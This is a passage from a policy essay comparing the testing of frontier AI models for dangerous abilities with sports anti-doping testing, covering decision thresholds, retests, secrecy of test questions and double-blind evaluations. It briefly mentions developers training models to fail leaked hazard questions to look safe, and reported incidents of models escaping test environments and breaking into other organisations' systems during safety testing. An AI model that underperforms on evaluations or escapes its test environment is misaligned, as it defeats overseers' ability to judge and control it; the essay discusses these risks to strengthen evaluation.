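Regulators and developers can narrow this difference by saying in advance what will follow from a test result. Karnofsky sketched a standard under which a company tests whether its system has a particular dangerous capability and, if so, holds the system back until certain safety measures are in place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. A company that released its model despite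 a bad result would then be breaking a published rule.

The two kinds of test would still need different standards of proof. A hearing panel in sport has to be fairly sure of a violation, because a mistake punishes an innocent person. Someone deciding whether to restrict a model has to weigh the harm that a restriction might prevent against its cost. A restriction is worthwhile if:

p × H × r > C

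Here p is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, H is the expected harm if it does and nobody acts, r is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and C is the cost of the restriction. The figures in the next table are all invented, with H set at 1 billion dollars. Each row gives the value of p at which it makes sense to move up to that row's measure from the one above it.

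| Measure | Harm prevented | Total cost | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | 50% | $2 million | 0.4% |
| Limit the model to vetted users | 80% | $32 million | 10% |
| Withdraw the model | 100% | $112 million | 40% |

A weak suspicion can justify adding a filter to a model, but withdrawing the model requires much better evidence. Sport also acts before it has full proof, since athletes can face a provisional suspension as soon as the laboratory reports an adverse finding. Sport's higher standard of proof would suit a charge that a developer had hidden a bad result, because that is an accusation of wrongdoing.

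A retest of stored urine also shows what was in an athlete's body on the day the sample was taken, whereas the danger from a model can change after its release even if its weights stay the same. The danger may grow as people connect the model to better tools, or shrink once there is a vaccine against a virus the model could help someone make. Testers who retest an old model therefore have to state which year's tools and defenses they are assuming.

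### Harm that a late finding can't undo

Although the IOC can take back a medal and give it to someone else, nobody can undo an attack that a model helped to plan or recall weights that strangers have downloaded.

Testing everything before release would not solve the problem. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that such testing suits products whose main risk is to the customer, such as cars and toys. A model can cause harm before it has any customers, for instance if someone steals it from the company.

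Testing an AI model can itself be dangerous, while testing a urine sample carries little risk. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026.

But a model can have a dangerous ability before that ability causes any harm, so if testers discover it before an attacker does, the developer may still be able to block it. Retests in sport can't restore everything either, such as a sprinter's missed chance to run in her only Olympic final, but they can stop a wrong result from standing.

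An early retest can prevent much more harm than a late one. Suppose a company offers a model for five years and the risk of misuse is the same each year. A retest after one year could remove up to 80 per cent of the total risk, and a retest after three years up to 40 per cent. The IOC could wait until close to the deadline to retest its stored samples, because delay mainly weakened deterrence and kept the rightful winners waiting. An AI custodian who did the same would leave people exposed to the hazard in the meantime.

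### Testing the same model without limit

Every test uses up some urine, so anti-doping organisations have to ration it. But people testing an AI model can copy it and run it as often as they can afford.

Being able to copy a model exactly is mostly an advantage. Several institutes can test identical copies at once, and a developer who disputes a result can repeat the test. That is a better check than a B sample, which is usually analysed by the same laboratory as the A sample. A result for one copy also holds for every identical copy in the same set-up, whereas one athlete's positive test reveals little about a teammate.

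Unlimited testing also produces false alarms. If testers run 100 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly indicating danger, they have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Testers can reduce this risk by following sport's two-stage procedure, in which they treat the first result as a screen and check it with new questions and a scoring rule fixed beforehand. If the second stage also has a 1 per cent error rate, the expected number of false alarms falls from 1 to 0.01.

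Developers can also copy a model, so a company could put hundreds of versions through practice tests and submit the one with the most reassuring score. An athlete may be able to buy a private urine test, but has only one body to prepare. Practice tests are less useful to a developer when the real test uses questions it hasn't seen.

### Many athletes and one tribunal, few developers and many laws

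According to *International Sports Regulation*, sports bodies invariably require athletes to accept the anti-doping rules and the jurisdiction of CAS, and athletes give up part of their rights to silence and privacy, among other things. No comparable contract binds American and Chinese AI developers to the same tribunal. The leading developers are also few and rich, and a government may hesitate to punish a company it regards as a national asset.

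The small number of developers also causes technical problems. WADA's statisticians had thousands of test results when they recalculated the growth hormone limits, but there are far too few leading models for testers to set a limit based on how unusual a score is. Testers have to compare models with people or with older models that proved safe. Because a handful of companies make all the models, testers also usually know whose model they are judging, even if it is labelled only with a code number, and they may hope that the company will hire them again.

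But not all athletes chose CAS freely, since they can't compete without accepting it. A government can set conditions on access to its market in the same way. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that under the EU's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines and even bans.

Within one country, AI companies could also answer to a common industry body. An article in Lawfare proposes one modelled on the self-regulatory organisations of American finance, which can fine, suspend or permanently bar a broker. The broker can appeal to the organisation, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. The AI version would deal only with catastrophic risks, and Congress would create an agency to supervise it. Because there are few developers, such a body could examine every leading model, whereas anti-doping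 organisations can test only some athletes on some days.

International arrangements are much less advanced. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reviews proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. One would have the United States and China start negotiating immediately and establish the agency by 2028. The paper warns that diplomacy may move too slowly for AI and that the industry could gain control of such an agency. Countries might still accept tests of each other's models out of self-interest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that such tests could ease a race by reassuring each side that the other is keeping an agreement to go slowly.

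Market access is the most practical substitute for athletes' contracts. It gives a government power over companies that want to sell in its country, but little over a foreign developer that publishes its weights for free.

### How secrecy wears out

An athlete hands over urine and never sees the analysis. The laboratory can use the same antibodies for years without showing them to anyone, and even Andrus Veerpalu's experts could not obtain the growth hormone kits. A chemical method also remains partly effective after athletes learn about it. Knowing which metabolite a laboratory looks for does not remove it from the urine, so an athlete can only switch to another drug or stop taking the drug earlier.

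Test questions lose their secrecy much faster than anti-doping detection methods do. An outside tester normally sends the questions to the developer's servers, where staff could read them at once. The non-profit OpenMined describes this as a risk of disclosing "the test" to the "tested" in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A developer that knows the questions can directly change the model's answers.

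The direction of the error depends on how the leak happens. Accidental contamination tends to raise a model's score, so testers will overestimate the hazard. A developer that wants its model to look safe can train it to refuse or fail the leaked questions, and testers will then underestimate the hazard. *M-GATE* (2026), which describes a translation benchmark, notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination but can't reverse it, and that the risk grows as a benchmark ages.

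The chance that a set of questions has leaked grows with each use. Suppose the set has a 5 per cent chance of leaking each time testers send it to a developer. After 20 uses, for example on four models from each of five developers, the chance that it is still secret is 36 per cent. If a safer procedure cut the risk to 0.5 per cent per use, the set would have a 90 per cent chance of still being secret.

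Publishing test questions does not always distort scores. *GIM* (2026) compared the results of 47 model configurations on the public and private halves of a reasoning test. The two halves ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public half. This is good evidence that the public questions had not inflated scores by then. It is weaker evidence about an older test, or about a hazard test on which a developer would prefer a low score.

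Testers can now keep their questions secret from the developer by using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the operator should not be able to read. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the tester supplies encrypted questions. Both approve the program that will run, and only the agreed results leave the enclave.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic could read the program that fed questions to the model, but not the questions. The test took less than two hours once everything was in the enclave. The partners used an old public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions, so they risked no real secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued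 that the methods then in use protected testers' secrets poorly.

In August 2026 Google let outsiders test one of its Gemini models without seeing the weights, using prompts that Google could not see (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined, whose software coordinated the work, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own unreleased prompts. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, used prompts from the industry group MLCommons.

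This removes much but not all of the difference between a chemical method and a set of questions. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the testers had to trust that the protection worked even against the company operating the machines. The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's smaller ones. Most testers have nothing like this arrangement. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to a new model, with limited use, and that some get only days for work that used to take weeks.

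### The case for secret tests and the case for published ones

Supporters of secret testing want tests that developers cannot prepare for. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes supervised tests with sealed questions, a question bank that testers keep renewing, and delayed publication. It would keep open benchmarks alongside these tests. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) also argues for a sealed exam, because developers can tune their prompts and settings to a well-known public test. Hazard tests have a second reason for secrecy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which concerns prompts that get models past their safeguards, warns that publishing the exact prompts would make misuse easier.

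Supporters of published tests want outsiders to be able to check the results. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Thorsten Holz discusses AI models that escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing these incidents, but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified them. Abdu and Jacobs write in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI companies also help to design and promote the evaluations that governments may use to regulate them. If such a test is secret, outsiders can't tell whether its design favours the companies.

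Published tests also make mistakes easier to find. *LLM Olympiad* notes that a change as small as the order of the examples in a prompt can shift a model's score. Outsiders can discover such an effect only if they can run the test themselves. Secrecy could also hide mistakes like the one in the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, where private tests weighted some skills wrongly.

In the United States, much of the argument in 2026 was about a different kind of secrecy. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that the government had reportedly told its testing body in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps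 details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date.

In September, Hale (2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*) reported that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for details of the framework. The government released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who had seen them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

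The equivalent in sport would be to keep the Prohibited List and the decision limits confidential as well as the laboratory methods. National security may justify withholding some details, such as a test that relies on an unpatched software vulnerability. But it is a poor reason to hide the general kinds of hazard the government tests for, since developers already publish their own lists. Developers also can't prepare a safer model to meet a standard they haven't seen.

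*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which publishing live questions makes a test less valid, because developers can optimise for them, while publishing the procedure makes it more valid, because outsiders can hold the testers to account. The procedure includes the method, the testers' qualifications and their checks for contamination. The paper concludes that tests should be neither fully public nor fully private. The model assumes both effects, so it can't show how large they are, but they fit the experience of anti-doping. The ski federation lost Veerpalu's case because it could not explain WADA's decision limits well enough, although the panel let WADA keep the test kits confidential.

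### A middle position

One possible compromise for AI, based on sport, is for the testing body to publish the hazard it tests for and the standard of proof, withhold the questions, and let an independent expert inspect them. That inspection would go further than sport does, because an athlete's own expert can't read WADA's Technical Notes.

Suppose a tester publishes a rule that a model is hazardous if it matches trained biologists on 200 unseen questions about laboratory work. The biologists average 50 per cent. With 200 questions, chance can easily move a score by several points, so the tester must also publish whether a model that scores within a few points of 50 per cent counts as hazardous.

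| Model's score | If the tester must prove the hazard | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| 44% or less | Passes | Passes |
| 45% to 55% | Passes | Fails |
| 56% or more | Fails | Fails |

The limits use 95 per cent confidence and treat the biologists' average as exact. Anti-doping follows the middle column for substances with a permitted threshold, where measurement uncertainty counts in the athlete's favour. For a severe hazard, the right-hand column is often more sensible, since a mistake would harm the public. A developer could fairly complain if it learned which column applied only after seeing its score.

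The expert would check that the questions measure the stated hazard, that the answers are correct, and that the testers have not dropped questions to get a particular result. At present readers often can't judge even the first of these. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* discusses the Claude Opus 4 report's private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. The report does not make clear whether the questions ask for simple facts or something harder. Publishing one example would have helped, and would have revealed only 3 per cent of the test. *M-GATE* avoids revealing any of its live test by publishing examples that are not in it.

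Finding an acceptable expert may be harder than writing the rules. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Few people know both virology and AI testing well, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to check whether companies' safety frameworks work. Licensing would let the government set rules on conflicts of interest and punish leaks, but it would not settle who should pay the evaluators. If developers paid them, the evaluators would be less independent.

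The expert also needs enough time and material. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) describes the problem in its title. An expert who has only an afternoon with the questions, and never sees the model's answers or the scoring, could make a bad test look credible.

MLCommons comes closest to the compromise. Under its jailbreak benchmark, overall results would be public, while authorised reviewers and affected organisations would have controlled access to the detailed evidence. Those organisations presumably include developers whose models did badly, who need the evidence to contest a result or fix a fault, much as an athlete needs the laboratory's documentation package. But a developer that has seen a prompt can block that prompt without fixing the underlying fault, so testers should retire disclosed prompts from the live test.

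Google's double-blind pilot solves the problem of withholding questions, but it doesn't ensure that the questions are good, so an independent reviewer would still have to read the prompts. The American framework withholds the standard itself, which is the reverse of what the compromise requires.

Publishing a standard inevitably lets a developer aim for a score just below the limit, as an athlete can try to stay under the reporting level for clomifene. Secret questions make it harder to aim precisely, and the testing body can change them without changing the standard. It therefore makes sense to publish the standard and keep the questions secret.

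### A model found hazardous after three years

Suppose a developer tests a model in January 2027, judges it safe and releases it. In January 2030 a custodian retests the stored snapshot, using better methods for drawing out its abilities, and finds that the model can guide a beginner through a step where most beginners fail when growing a dangerous virus.

The custodian should first repeat the test with new questions and compare beginners who use the model with beginners who have only a search engine. This might take some weeks. If the developer still offers the model, it should add a temporary filter at once, since even a small chance that the finding is right would justify doing so.

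The Federation of American Scientists notes that companies already test for such abilities, but that it is unclear what should happen when they find one. It proposes an early-warning system that would pass the results to people who can act on them, so that they have time to coordinate and prepare defences. The options for responding depend greatly on whether the developer has published the model's weights.

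| Action | Closed weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Block dangerous requests | The developer can do it for every user | Works only on services that add the filter |
| Withdraw the model | Ends access, unless someone has stolen the weights | Ends official downloads, but leaves existing copies |
| Replace it with a safer version | The developer can move all users to it | Users can keep the old version |
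| Look for past misuse | Possible if the developer kept usage records | Nearly impossible for people who ran the model on their own computers |
| Retest related models | The developer knows most versions and successors | Anyone can retest them, but nobody has a complete list |

With closed weights, the developer can end most of the danger within days. It can't undo misuse from the previous three years, but it may be able to find some of it. If its records show that a few users asked for help with that step, investigators can look into those users. Searching the records would raise serious privacy questions, and it could reach back only as far as the company keeps conversations. A company that deletes them after 30 days could search only the last month of the three years.

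The developer should also retest models that learned from this one. Other companies may have trained their own models on its answers, and withdrawing the original would not affect those models.

The developer can do far less once it has published a model's weights. If 10,000 people had downloaded the model and 99 per cent of them agreed to delete it, a hundred copies would remain. Their owners would probably include anyone who wanted the model for an attack. In the formula for restrictions, r might be close to 1 for withdrawing a closed model and close to 0 for deleting the official download of an open one.

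Most of the useful work would then be outside AI. Companies that make DNA to order could screen more carefully for the virus, laboratories could tighten control of the materials needed for that step, and health agencies could prepare tests and vaccines. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, but they may take years. The custodian should therefore confidentially warn the people responsible for them. An anti-doping organisation can name the drug it found without creating a new danger, but if the custodian published how testers brought out the model's ability, owners of the remaining copies would learn what to try.

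One advantage of published weights in this example is that outsiders could have retested the model without the developer's permission or an archive, so someone might have found the ability in 2028 instead of 2030. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues more generally that restricting access to models may undermine safety. But attackers could have made the same discovery, and an earlier warning helps only if defenders can act on it. Since so little can be done after weights are published, a developer should need stronger evidence of safety to publish them than to offer the same model through its own servers.

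The finding would not by itself justify punishing the developer. Strict liability is defensible in sport because athletes can usually avoid banned drugs by taking care, and because the rules allow shorter bans for those who were not at fault. But in 2027 the developer could not have used an elicitation method that did not yet exist. If its stored records showed that its staff had found the ability before release and left it out of the safety report, a regulator could punish the concealment. It could also punish the developer for offering the model without new safeguards after the custodian's warning.
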